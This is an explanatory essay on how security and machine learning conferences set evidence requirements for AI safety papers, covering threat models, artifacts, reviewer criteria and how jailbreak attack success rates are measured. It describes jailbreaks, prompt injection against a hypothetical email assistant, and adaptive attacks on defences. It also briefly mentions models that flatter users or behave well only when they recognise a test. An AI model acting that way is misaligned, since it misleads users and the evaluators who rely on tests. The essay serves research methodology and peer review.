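# How conference subject areas shape the evidence required for AI safety claims

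## How a subject label leads to reviewers and to evidence requirements

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems fail or do harm, and how to prevent it. Much of the technical work appears at conferences in three fields: machine learning, natural language processing (NLP, the study of software that handles human language) and computer security. These *venues* (conferences or journals that review and publish papers) sort submissions by subject, which helps determine who reviews a paper and what evidence they expect. A method for keeping a chatbot from giving dangerous instructions could go to a conference in any of the three fields, under a heading such as security, language models or ethics. Experiments that satisfy one group of reviewers might not convince another.

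### Why conferences matter so much

Researchers in most sciences publish their major results in journals, but computer scientists mostly publish theirs at conferences. *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of research evaluation in Hungary, cites a German Research Foundation report that found computer science to be the only field where conference papers play a central role. *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (2021), a history of American computing, quotes the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, who dates the dominance of conferences to the early 1980s.

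Computer scientists publish at conferences partly for speed and prestige. *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science* (2018) lists a fixed timetable, a wait of only a few months between submission and acceptance, and the chance to meet other researchers. *Journals for Certification, Conferences for Rapid Dissemination* (2011) observes that the field typically judges the quality of research by whether a selective conference accepted it. Lance Fortnow complained in Communications of the ACM in 2009 that the system had fractured the discipline and pushed it toward short-term work written for deadlines. A theorist defending conferences in the same magazine replied that deadlines also make reviewing more efficient.

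When a paper makes a safety claim, authors and reviewers have little time before the deadline, and little space, to argue about whether the authors attacked their own system hard enough. At the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they had three rounds of discussion, each limited to 5,000 characters.

### From label to decision

Authors start from the *call for papers*, which states a venue's scope, rules and submission requirements. They then choose an *area label*, the subject category for their submission, which venues variously call an area, track, topic or primary area. Chairs can reject a paper without full review, which is known as *desk rejection*. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, lists unacceptable formatting and simultaneous submission elsewhere as example reasons in its *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines*.

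Papers that survive this go to reviewers drawn from a group called the *reviewer pool*. Organisers now receive too many submissions to match papers to reviewers by hand. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to *Retrieve-then-Disambiguate* (2026). Software estimates how relevant each reviewer is to each paper, then assigns reviewers within workload limits. *RATE* (2026) sorts the evidence of relevance into reviewers' bids for papers, similarity between a submission and a reviewer's profile, and networks of citation and co-authorship.

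The area label is only one of several signals for matching papers with reviewers. Some venues use it directly. Reviewers for the neural networks conference IJCNN select one primary and up to three secondary subject areas, according to IJCNN's *Access the Review System*. At other venues, a paper's wording may matter as much as its label. A paper with many security terms in its abstract can reach security specialists even if it is filed under a general area, and a paper filed under security may not reach them if its abstract is about fairness.

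An *area chair*, a researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers, can correct some bad matches. ACL Rolling Review is the reviewing service that the main NLP conferences share. Its *ARR Area Chair Guidelines* let area chairs sort candidate reviewers by research area and affinity score, but at that stage they can use only reviewers already in the pool. The service also warns reviewers that matches will not always be perfect, for example when a paper is very novel, and a good deal of AI safety work is novel.

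Reviewers then assess the paper against the venue's written criteria and score it, and the area chair recommends acceptance or rejection. The NeurIPS organisers tell area chairs in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that their judgement "largely determines our program". At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), senior area chairs keep decisions consistent across area chairs and help settle borderline papers.

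### Four ways a label could change the evidence

A subject label could affect the evidence in a published paper by determining whether the paper is in scope, steering it to particular reviewers, triggering written requirements, or influencing which authors submit.

The sociology of classification helps most with scope. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things so that they can do some kind of work. Ideally the boxes follow consistent principles, never overlap and cover everything, but Bowker and Star found no working system that met this ideal. Their main example is the international list of diseases and causes of death, whose categories shifted with the concerns of the people keeping the records. British records for 1650 count 31 people killed by wolves. By 1948 the international list had no category for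 wolves, only for venomous and non-venomous animals, with dogs and rats listed separately. "Each standard and each category valorizes some point of view and silences another," they write, and they regard this as unavoidable. A conference's list of subject areas is a small classification system. If it has one area for attacks and another for social effects, a paper about a chatbot that misleads people without any attacker may fit badly in both.

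Reviewer selection matters if different communities count different things as evidence. Karin Knorr Cetina (1999), in *Epistemic Cultures*, compared laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology and argued that each science has its own culture of knowing. Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* gives examples. Particle physicists told her that purely experimental data "mean nothing by themselves", and they accept a number as a result only when it comes with simulations, corrections and long lists of error terms. They even treat disagreement between theories as an error to calculate. When a reaction fails, molecular biologists tend to vary the procedure until something works, without first studying why it failed. Both approaches succeed. Knorr Cetina studied laboratories, not conference reviewers, so her work gives a reason to look for such differences in AI but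 can't show that they exist there.

Some evidence suggests that decisions differ by subject. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026, grouped by content into 219 topics. Among papers with an average score near 5.0, the five most favoured topics had an average acceptance rate of 52.6% and the five least favoured 6.6%. But in 2026 the median gap between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. The data can't show whether the differences come from harsher scoring, better papers or sound judgement by area chairs. Because the data concern acceptance, they also don't show whether any topic's reviewers ask for stronger experiments.

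Written requirements are easier to observe. A venue can require a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. It can also ask for *artifacts*, the code, data, models and scripts behind a paper's results. Artifacts affect *reproducibility*, which is whether others can obtain the results from those materials or from the paper's description. When a rule applies only to one track or label, that track or label directly changes what a paper must provide. A paper can still meet the requirement without substance, for example by describing an attacker too weak to matter.

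### Why authors' own choices confuse comparisons

Authors choose where to send their work, and they may choose a venue that suits the way they already work. So if a count showed that papers at security conferences test their defences more severely than papers at machine learning conferences, the security reviewers might not be the reason.

Authors' choice of venue can create a large difference in how severely venues' papers are tested, even if neither venue changes any experiment. In an invented example, 80% of 100 security-trained authors test severely wherever they publish, as do 20% of 100 other authors, and each author writes one paper. The security venue attracts 80 of the security-trained authors and 20 of the others, and the rest choose the machine learning venue. If each group has the same proportion of severe testers at both venues, the security venue publishes 64 + 4 = 68 severely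 tested papers out of 100 and the machine learning venue publishes 16 + 16 = 32, a gap of 36 percentage points.

Authors move between venues on a large scale. Jurgens (2026), in *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, followed 4,181 established NLP researchers. The average share of their papers at NLP venues was about 76–80% until 2020 and fell to 63% by 2025, while the share at general machine learning venues rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31%. Jurgens attributes 58% of the rise at machine learning venues to authors sending work on the same topics to different venues. That estimate uses very broad subject categories, and under a finer grouping the authors who moved had also changed topics more than those who stayed.

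Researchers may choose a venue for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Jurgens found that papers at general machine learning venues drew about 75% more citations than closely matched papers at NLP venues, and about 118% more when he compared papers by the same author. He doesn't claim that the venue caused the difference, but a researcher who wants citations could reasonably choose a general machine learning venue on the basis of these results.

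Authors also bring habits formed outside conferences. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions, and noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation.

A better test would follow the same authors across venues, or one venue before and after it changed a rule. Even the same-author comparison could be biased, since people may save their most thorough papers for the venue they think is most demanding.

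### What an attack success rate can support

Much of the disputed evidence is about the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of test inputs, on which an attack achieves its stated goal. The attack may be a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a language model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse, or a *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them. Testers decide on a *static attack* in advance, without regard to the defence, and design an *adaptive attack* using knowledge of the particular defence they are testing.

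In a hypothetical test, three static attacks target a defence on the same 100 inputs. They succeed on 5, 8 and 10 inputs, and no two succeed on the same input.

| Figure | Calculation | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | 23 successes in 300 attempts | An attacker who picks one of the three at random, and tries it once on a random test input, succeeds about one time in thirteen |
| 10% | The strongest attack alone | An attacker restricted to the best of the three succeeds on one test input in ten |
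| 23% | Inputs that fall to at least one attack | An attacker free to try all three succeeds on 23 of these 100 inputs |

All three figures are correct, but a paper that reports only the first makes the defence look three times as strong as a paper that reports the last. Adding a fourth attack that never works would lower the mean to 5.75%, although the same 23 inputs would still fail. If the attacks had succeeded on the same inputs as far as possible, only 10 would have failed. In general, the share of inputs that fail under at least one attack lies between the highest single rate and the sum of the rates.

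The 23% is a lower bound for an attacker who has those three attacks and perhaps better ones. The static results don't establish an upper bound, since a determined attacker might use an adaptive attack that breaks 60 of the 100 inputs. A failed adaptive attack doesn't establish an upper bound either, though it is much stronger evidence if the people who designed it understood the defence and tried hard.

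Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that a success rate estimates a quantity that only a threat model can define. The threat model has to specify what counts as success, which goals the attacker might have, and the conditions the attacker works under. They re-examined a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31%. The first score counted a request as broken if the best of 392 responses was harmful, while the second allowed only one response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison could not show which method was better. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that reported rates change with the number of attempts and the procedure for judging success.

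### Safety claims with no attacker

*Robustness* is how well a system keeps working when its inputs change. Inputs can change by chance or because an adversary changes them, and the two causes call for different tests. For chance changes, the natural evidence is average performance over typical conditions. If fog appears on one road in fifty, a driving system's performance in fog makes up about one-fiftieth of that average. An adversary would choose fog every time, so the average is weak evidence of how the system would perform under attack.

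Many safety claims involve no adversary. A hiring system may favour one group of applicants, a medical model may fail on an unfamiliar scanner, and people who rely on an assistant may lose skills. These cases have no attacker for a threat model to describe, so it would be more useful for reviewers to ask for a description of the people affected, a sensible comparison group, and some reason to think that the measurement captures the harm.

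Researchers disagree about the value of human-subject studies. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Respondents rated ways to investigate four risks. Sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with its social setting, rated human-subject studies 0.74 points higher than methods such as automated benchmarks. The gap was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers. One technical interviewee thought qualitative evidence was perhaps "easier to manipulate" than numbers, while another complained that benchmark scales are arbitrary. The sample came mainly from one interdisciplinary conference, and the study did not examine reviewing directly, but the results suggest that different reviewer pools could judge a study of skill loss differently.

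Threat models are awkward to apply to a model's own tendencies. A model can flatter its users without an attacker, and ordinary studies of its behaviour may be enough. But if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a fixed test can mislead in much the same way as a static attack, even though nobody is attacking. The useful part of a threat model is then its account of the attacker's information and capabilities, applied to the model itself.

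## Computer security conferences and the required threat model

Computer security researchers study systems that somebody might try to break, so they usually begin by describing the attacker. The field has four leading general conferences: the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), the USENIX Security Symposium, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). All four accept papers about attacks on machine learning (ML) systems and defences for them. CCS and USENIX Security require these papers to describe the attacker, while S&P and NDSS have no such rule.

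The wording of a rule affects how binding it is. An author who ignores a "must" risks rejection, sometimes before review. Reviewers can object if an author ignores a "should", but ignoring "encouraged" usually has little consequence. The latest calls for papers compare as follows.

| Venue | Threat model in ML security papers | Artifacts | What reviewers can do about a missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
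| CCS 2026 | Must, in the ML security track, unless the authors justify an exception | Must supply them or explain why not | Ask for a minor revision |
| USENIX Security '27 | Should | Must supply them or explain why not, and must release what can be public | Accept with small changes, or reject |
| S&P 2027 | No separate rule | Strongly encouraged at submission | Request new material during the rebuttal |
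| NDSS 2027 | No separate rule | Strongly encouraged after acceptance | Ask for a major revision |

### Describing the attacker

ACM CCS divides its papers among tracks. Its 2026 *Call for Papers* describes each track as a "separate mini-conference" with its own chairs and programme committee, the group of researchers who review the submissions. Authors choose one track when they register a paper, a week before the submission deadline, and can't change it afterwards. They also explain in about 200 words why the track is the best match, and the organisers desk-reject papers if this justification is empty or "dubious".

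At CCS, an author's choice of track largely determines which committee judges the paper, although the chairs can move a paper and committee members sometimes review for other tracks. The choice affects who reviews the paper much more than it does at venues where the area label is one signal among several.

Papers in the track called Security and Privacy of Machine Learning must include a threat model with four parts:

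1. the attackers the authors have in mind
2. the threat surfaces, meaning the parts of the system open to attack, which may include much more than the model
3. generality, for example a demonstration that the attack works across several model architectures or families
4. the practicality of the attack.

ACM CCS also wants threat models that could occur in practice, and an evaluation linked to the threat model and the paper's motivating scenario.

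USENIX lists the same four parts almost word for word in its guidance for ML papers, but tells authors that they "should" provide them. CCS authors who think their paper belongs in the track without a threat model can argue for an exception in their track justification. USENIX has no written exception, though the word "should" leaves some room for one.

It's less clear how CCS enforces its threat model requirement. The organisers open the call with a list of rules and promise to desk-reject any paper that breaks one. That list includes the track justification but not the threat model. Presumably the track chairs and reviewers decide how to handle a paper whose threat model is missing or weak.

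Suppose researchers apply the four parts to a filter they built to protect an email assistant from prompt injection. Their attacker is a stranger who can email the user but can't see inside the assistant. The threat surfaces are the message text, the attachments, the filter and the tools the assistant can use. For generality, the researchers test assistants built on models from several companies. The attack is practical because it takes one email.

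That threat model is respectable and covers every item on the list, but the researchers haven't said whether the stranger knows about the filter. They could test the filter on attacks that other people wrote before it existed, report a low attack success rate, and still comply with the rule. The four parts suit attack papers better than defence papers. For a defence, readers most need to know what the attacker knows about it and how hard the attacker will work to get round it.

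### Which papers belong

CCS and USENIX both separate the security of machine learning from the use of machine learning in security. At USENIX, a new ML method for detecting network intrusions belongs under network security. The USENIX organisers give earlier papers as examples. KnowPhish uses language models to detect phishing websites, so it would go under web security. PentestGPT uses them for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), so it would go under systems security. A benchmark of prompt injection attacks and defences would go under security of ML. In its 2027 call, USENIX also lists security of ML and privacy of ML as separate topics, while CCS combines them in one track.

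The USENIX rule also places some attacks on ML systems in other subject areas. For example, a new attack on an ML system that detects phishing websites should go under web security. A similar paper submitted to a web security track at CCS would not have to include the four-part threat model, because CCS requires it only in the ML track. The written requirements for the same experiments would therefore depend on the track. The practical difference could be small, since reviewers of web security papers may well expect a threat model anyway.

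USENIX and ACM CCS both turn away robustness research that has no adversary. USENIX wants robustness papers to include someone who deliberately tries to affect the system's performance. Papers that mainly help a model cope with noisy data are out of scope, and the organisers desk-reject them. ACM CCS excludes work on general properties of ML, such as robustness to natural noise, when it lacks clear security implications. Purely theoretical work needs "actionable security insights" to be in scope.

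CCS also excludes papers that present "collections of examples or trial-and-error probes" or lack methodical rigour, which affects a lot of research on chatbots. This would probably exclude a study in which a researcher tried fifty prompts on one chatbot and published the seven that worked. The organisers prefer attack patterns that carry over between models, frameworks for assessing risk, systematic descriptions of a problem, and defences with a clear justification.

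NDSS and IEEE S&P have less detailed scope rules. NDSS lists the security of systems based on AI and large language models among its topics, but a sub-committee on "Topic Concerns" reviews papers of questionable fit and may desk-reject those whose main contribution is to AI or ML. S&P has a general requirement that papers have a clear application to security or privacy. It also requires authors who use or study generative AI to disclose and justify this on the submission form, which affects nearly every paper on language models. The chairs can desk-reject papers that don't comply.

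ACM ASIACCS, the Asian counterpart of CCS, is unclear about which machine learning papers it accepts. Its 2027 *Call for Papers* discourages submissions "focusing primarily on blockchains or machine learning", yet one of the conference's seven tracks is AI Security, which has three chairs while every other track has two. These are compatible if the organisers mean to discourage only papers that contribute solely to machine learning, which is roughly NDSS's rule. But an author with a new training method that makes a model harder to jailbreak might reasonably wonder whether to submit it.

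### Who asks for an adaptive attack

None of these venues mentions adaptive attacks in its call for papers, and USENIX doesn't mention them in its separate guidance for ML papers either. No public reviewer guide from the four leading conferences seems to require them. A defence paper can therefore meet every written rule even if nobody has designed an attack against that defence.

The closest thing to a requirement is the ACM CCS rule that a paper's evaluation must fit its threat model. If the authors say that their attacker understands the defence, a reviewer can insist on an attack that uses this understanding. If they don't specify what the attacker knows, the reviewer has no specific rule to cite. Many security reviewers will still ask for such an attack, since cryptographers have long assumed that an attacker knows how a system works. But two similar papers could be treated differently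 if only one has a reviewer who cares about this.

The venues also differ in how authors can respond to a reviewer's request. At NDSS, reviewers can return a paper for major revision with a list of tasks, which may include new experiments. In the summer cycle for 2027, authors had three weeks to complete the tasks. That is a short time to design a serious attack on one's own defence, but *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reported that NDSS accepted 87.3% of papers given a major revision that year. ACM ASIACCS also offers a major revision to a small number of papers from its first round.

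The other three leading conferences give authors less room to add material during review. ACM CCS offers only a minor revision, for changes such as small additional experiments. At IEEE S&P, the committee assigns either an interactive or a non-interactive rebuttal to each paper that reaches the second round of review. Authors may add new material only in an interactive rebuttal, and only if the reviewers requested it. The committee immediately rejects any paper whose non-interactive rebuttal contains new material.

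USENIX abolished major revisions starting with its 2026 symposium. Reviewers can still accept a paper on condition that a committee member, called a shepherd, supervises and approves the final changes. For 2027, USENIX's examples of such changes are text changes, clarifications and an explicit discussion of limitations. A reviewer who thinks a defence needs a much stronger test may therefore have to choose between rejecting the paper and accepting it with an admission that the test is missing.

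In *CFP Changes for the 2024 Conference*, IEEE S&P's organisers complained that reviewers kept asking for more work than was reasonable. When they wrote, reviewers for the 2023 conference had accepted about 1.5% of papers outright and another 5% or so on condition of revisions. The organisers called the combined rate of 6.5% "simply unacceptable". They guessed that reviewers would accept more papers if their criticisms were published alongside the work, so they introduced public meta-reviews.

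IEEE S&P still publishes a meta-review of under 500 words with each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting the paper and its remaining concerns. Authors can publish a reply with the same word limit. They can also address a concern in the final version, and the shepherd removes it from the meta-review if the changes are good enough.

A meta-review could be quite useful for a defence paper. If the authors tested only static attacks, the committee can record this where readers will find it, which gives the authors a reason to run an adaptive attack before publication. If they don't, the paper still counts as an S&P paper, and anyone who reads only the abstract will miss the warning. Meta-reviews cover only accepted papers, so outsiders can't tell how often S&P reviewers reject defences because the authors' attacks were too weak.

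Reviewers can also relax unwritten standards in an author's favour. In *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, a committee member explains that even a striking technical finding usually needs a scientific framing. The member also describes a paper that the committee accepted despite its rather thin framing because the vulnerabilities it reported were so serious.

### Artifacts and replication

CCS and USENIX are much more specific about artifacts. Both require an appendix called Open Science, in which authors list everything that reviewers need to evaluate the main contributions, explain how to get access, and justify anything missing. Both now give authors three days after the paper deadline to upload the material, and authors can't change it after that. CCS desk-rejects papers with empty or dubious artifacts. Its reviewers may also reject a paper if the authors give no convincing reason for withholding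 material needed to evaluate a central contribution. USENIX accepts a paper only on condition that the authors publish whatever artifacts can be public.

IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to provide an anonymous repository when they submit. NDSS strongly encourages authors to release their artifacts after acceptance. ACM ASIACCS requires an Open Science appendix of at most half a page and can desk-reject papers without one, but nobody formally evaluates the artifacts.

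Both ACM CCS and USENIX allow authors to withhold material that attackers could misuse. This is sensible when the material is a working jailbreak for a product that millions of people use, but it makes the result harder to check and stops other researchers from trying the same attack on later defences. CCS encourages these authors to supply a partial or redacted version. USENIX asks them to give reviewers the material in confidence if they can, and to say in the appendix that they won't publish it.

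After a paper is accepted, a separate committee may examine its artifacts in a process called *artifact evaluation*. USENIX made one part of this compulsory for its 2026 symposium. At least two committee members checked that each submission's promised material was publicly available and matched what the authors had originally submitted. The material had to be in a permanent repository, not on a personal website or GitHub page. Authors could then apply for two optional badges, one for artifacts that work and one for results that the committee reproduces. At ACM CCS, the whole evaluation is optional.

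Conferences get more artifacts when they require them. *USENIX Security*, a statistics page on artifact evaluation, lists 142 artifacts for 2024 and 394 for 2025, the year USENIX introduced its open science policy. The number with a badge for working artifacts rose more slowly, from 126 to 204, so the share with that badge fell from 89% to 52%. In 2024 the artifacts came from volunteers, who tend to want the badges. The share probably fell because the new policy brought in everyone else, not because the code got worse. At NDSS, where submitting artifacts is voluntary, a companion page called *NDSS* lists 114 artifacts for 2026, which is about 43% of the 265 papers accepted that year.

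A reproduced result can still overstate security. A reproducibility badge means only that someone else ran the same attacks and got roughly the same results. If those attacks were static, an adaptive attack might succeed far more often.

Artifacts make that stronger test easier to run, because anyone with the code can design an attack for it. Reviewers could do this, but they rarely have time. At NDSS in 2025, according to Okhravi and Pöpper, 167 committee members wrote 3,629 reviews, an average of nearly 22 each. Other researchers are more likely to run the test after publication.

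Those researchers have just lost a place to publish. In the call for its 2025 symposium, USENIX (2024) described papers on when replication is feasible as "especially welcome". For 2026, it still invited replication papers that verify, refute or refine earlier results. The 2027 call lists "No Replication submissions" among its changes without explanation, and the organisers don't appear to have given a reason elsewhere. They may have wanted to reduce the workload or received few good replications, but both are guesses.

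The change probably matters less for re-tests that break a defence, because researchers can present a new attack. A careful re-test that finds a defence still works is harder to present as original research, although it would help people decide which defences to trust. Some of this work could go into systematisation of knowledge papers, which analyse a whole body of research and may add new experiments. NDSS explicitly allows such papers to replicate and compare earlier solutions, and IEEE S&P welcomes ones that test long-held beliefs with compelling evidence. USENIX also takes systematisation papers, but ACM CCS doesn't.

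### Are the gates worth having?

There is a strong practical case for strict entry rules, because removing papers that belong at another conference helps if each committee member has more than twenty to review. Valid submissions to NDSS rose from 694 in 2024 to 1,311 in 2025, and the security of ML, AI and language models was the largest topic among both accepted and rejected papers. Christina Pöpper, one of the programme chairs, wrote in an article for NDSS (2025) that the area was "highly competitive and perhaps noisy". She suggested responding with stricter submission guidelines, new ways of reviewing and larger reviewer pools.

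Security conferences enforce their submission rules. Doupé (2025), in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, quotes the chairs of USENIX Security '25, who rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking submission policies. That figure covers every kind of violation, so it doesn't show how many ML papers were rejected as out of scope.

The rules should also improve the evidence in accepted papers. Authors who have to describe a practical attack must consider who would carry it out and what resources they would need. Readers can then judge whether the attack success rate measures something they care about. Requiring generality also helps, because an attack that works on only one model may stop working when the developer updates that model.

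The CCS rule excluding trial-and-error probes is harder to defend in full. A list of successful prompts is poor evidence of how often a model fails, since the author may have discarded hundreds of unsuccessful ones. But a single well-documented example can show that a failure is possible. Researchers often find a new kind of failure before they can explain it or measure how common it is. Under the CCS rule, they might have to wait to publish until they can do so, or publish elsewhere.

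The threat model requirement is a bigger obstacle for safety research that has no attacker. A paper about a medical model that fails on an unfamiliar scanner would be out of scope at USENIX Security. At CCS, researchers could argue that the paper doesn't need a threat model, but it would still fall under the separate exclusion of general ML properties. Research on some harms to people can fit under a different topic. For example, the human aspects topic at USENIX Security includes protecting users from harassment and misinformation.

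When a failure originates in the model, such as flattering its users, authors could treat the model as the attacker. The four-part list doesn't forbid this, though reviewers used to human attackers might find it strained. The rules could also lead authors to add an attacker just to get a paper accepted. A study of chatbots that accidentally reveal private data might become a study of someone deliberately extracting it, even if accidents are the bigger problem.

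A security conference can still reasonably concentrate on security. Organisers can't cover every way software goes wrong, and a committee of security researchers may not be the best judge of a medical model. The written exception at CCS is a good compromise, provided the chairs sometimes grant it. The exclusions do more damage if people treat publication at a security conference as the main sign of serious safety research, because careful work on accidents can't get that recognition.

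The newer IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which held its fourth meeting in Munich in March 2026, covers some of the topics that the security conferences exclude. In its call, SaTML invited papers on attacks and defences, as the security conferences do, but also on fairness, interpretability, verification, and "secure and safe machine learning in practice". A study of a hiring system that favours one group of applicants would fit there even if it involved no attacker. The older IEEE S&P based its generative AI policy on the one SaTML adopted for 2026.

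### Committees that overlap

Security reviewers and ML reviewers overlap. The IEEE S&P 2027 committee includes Nicolas Papernot, who is affiliated with the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute and Google DeepMind, and Jamie Hayes of Google DeepMind. Both have published at machine learning conferences. One of the chairs of the AI Security track at ACM ASIACCS works at Meta. Another, Jinyuan Jia of Penn State, is also on the S&P committee, as is Neil Gong, one of the two ASIACCS programme chairs.

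Some researchers also hold committee roles at several security conferences. Doupé has been a track chair for CCS, a vice chair for USENIX Security and an associate chair for S&P. A few examples don't establish how much the committees overlap, or whether these people ask for different evidence at different venues. But if the same researcher reviews a defence paper at both S&P and a machine learning conference, the reviewer's background can't explain a difference between the two reviews. The difference might come from the venue's written rules or from the other people in the discussion.

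The track system at ACM CCS could reduce the influence of reviewers from other areas of security, since most papers about attacks on ML go to a committee chosen for that subject. These specialists are better placed to know which attack would defeat a particular defence, but researchers from network or software security may be quicker to notice that the attacker in the paper has no realistic way into the system. CCS warns authors that anyone on the programme committee may have to review their paper, so a paper could still get both kinds of reviewer.

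## Machine learning conferences and the broad category of societal considerations

ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, the leading general conferences in machine learning, accept papers on topics from optimisation to climate models. Security is a small part of what they publish, and none has a track like the machine learning security track at ACM CCS. They classify safety work under broad subject areas, and reviewers judge it by much the same criteria as any other paper.

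### What the labels cover

One of the 20 topics in ICLR's call for its 2027 conference is "societal considerations including fairness, safety, privacy". ICLR used the same wording in its 2026 call, but that year's submission form, on which authors chose one of 21 primary areas for their paper, had the longer label "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations". *Alignment* is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

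One of ICML's ten topics in 2026 was "trustworthy machine learning", with reliability, causality, fairness, interpretability, privacy, robustness and safety as examples. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* lists 21 topics, none of which mentions safety, robustness, privacy or security. The closest is "Socio-technical aspects of AI", which suits a study of how people use chatbots much better than it suits an attack on an image classifier.

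Authors therefore have some freedom in choosing a label. These are plausible choices for four invented papers:

| Paper | ICLR 2027 | ICML 2026 | NeurIPS 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defence against jailbreaks | Societal considerations | Trustworthy machine learning | Language models |
| A benchmark of jailbreaks | Societal considerations, or datasets and benchmarks | Trustworthy machine learning, or evaluation | The separate Evaluations & Datasets track |
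| A method for interpreting a model's internal workings | Visualization or interpretation | Trustworthy machine learning | Deep learning |
| A study of bias in a hiring model | Societal considerations | Trustworthy machine learning | Socio-technical aspects |

Papers under the ICLR label need very different kinds of evidence. For an adversarial attack, readers want to know the success rate and what the attacker could see and change. Privacy researchers may prove a limit on how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data, or try to extract the data. Fairness researchers compare outcomes between groups of people. Alignment researchers may study a model that misbehaves without any attacker.

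One 2026 submission in this category presented an attack on neural image codecs, which are trained models for compressing pictures. The researchers measured how badly they could distort the decompressed image while keeping their changes to the original hard to notice. An expert on bias in hiring works in the same category but probably couldn't tell whether the researchers had chosen the right attacks for comparison.

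Policy arguments get more tailored treatment through separate tracks for position papers at ICML and NeurIPS. At ICML, a position paper must include a section on credible opposing views. Reviewers rate how well the authors support their position and how much useful discussion it might start, and they aren't supposed to comment on whether they agree. Papers that propose a defence have no such special form.

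### A label that does change the criteria

In 2026, NeurIPS began requiring main-track authors to choose a contribution type as well as a subject: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility, or Negative Results. Nobody can change the type after submission. Reviewers score every paper on quality, clarity, significance and originality, but they interpret these criteria differently for each type. In a theory paper, quality mostly means correct proofs and appropriate assumptions, and reviewers shouldn't penalise a lack of experiments. A use-inspired paper has to address a need that already exists outside the NeurIPS community. A negative results paper has to present a surprising result and analyse it in more depth than a simple report of a failed experiment would.

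In a blog post, NeurIPS (2026) illustrated the types with well-known papers. The chairs put two papers about the meaning of fairness in different places. Kleinberg and colleagues studied whether a risk score can satisfy several definitions of fairness at once, and the chairs chose Negative Results for their impossibility result. Dwork and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness towards individuals. Although that paper is largely theoretical, the chairs would send it to the Evaluations & Datasets track, which has a different review form. They classified Bubeck and Sellke's paper on robustness as Theory because the two prove how many parameters a model needs to fit its data smoothly. These are the chairs' opinions about where such papers would belong now, so they don't show how reviewers originally treated them.

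The contribution type could greatly affect what evidence a defence needs. Suppose researchers prove that changing an image by less than a certain amount can't fool their classifier. If they submit the paper under Theory, they don't have to attack the classifier. That's reasonable, since the proof covers every attack within its assumptions, but a real attacker might rotate the image or make a larger change. Reviewers would have to notice this when judging whether the assumptions are appropriate.

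A paper that breaks somebody else's defence might do better under the General type than as a negative result, even though it seems to fit the latter. Negative results have to meet a high bar for originality. If reviewers already expect most defences to fail, another failure may not surprise them, however useful it is to people who rely on the defence.

### Soundness and what reviewers have to check

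The most important criterion for a safety claim is usually *soundness*, which ICML defines most fully. Reviewers consider whether the authors support their claims, use appropriate methods, design their experiments well, and are honest about weaknesses. They score soundness from 1 to 4, separately from significance and originality, so a paper with modest findings can still score highly on soundness. NeurIPS reviewers assess nearly the same things under "quality". ICLR's 2026 guide has reviewers answer four questions, including whether the paper supports its claims with correct and rigorous results.

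ICML used to ask about evidence a bit more directly. On its 2025 form, it asked reviewers whether the claims had "clear and convincing evidence" and, if not, which claims lacked it. It also asked whether they had checked the validity of the experimental designs. In 2026, ICML moved these questions into its general guidance on soundness.

None of the three conferences mentions threat models or adaptive attacks in its reviewer instructions. A reviewer can still use the general criteria to object when authors claim that their filter stops jailbreaks but test it only on static attacks, since those tests don't support the claim. But the reviewer has to know that attackers adapt, and has to think the omission is serious.

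Even a reviewer who notices the problem can recommend acceptance. ICML and NeurIPS both use a six-point scale for the overall recommendation, on which a 4 leans towards acceptance. Both give "limited evaluation" as an example of a weakness that a paper with this score might have. This makes sense for a new training method tested on only three datasets, since it probably works to some degree on a fourth. It makes less sense for a defence, since one that stops three old attacks may not stop a new one at all.

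NeurIPS has the most detailed written requirements of the three. Authors must complete a checklist of 16 questions, and NeurIPS desk-rejects papers without it. The questions cover topics such as the scope of the claims, limitations, proofs, reproducibility, statistical significance and the use of human subjects. Authors may answer "No" if they give a good reason, and doing so generally isn't grounds for rejection.

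The checklist has no question about who the attacker is. Its question about safeguards covers the release of models that people could misuse, not how well a defence works. The question on statistical significance doesn't help much either. If a static attack succeeds 5% of the time, readers can use error bars to estimate how much that figure would vary if someone ran the attack again, but not how often a better attack would succeed.

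The question on limitations is more useful. Authors should state any strong assumptions and consider what would happen if these were false. This is a natural place to admit that the attacker in the experiments knew nothing about the defence. NeurIPS also promises to tell reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

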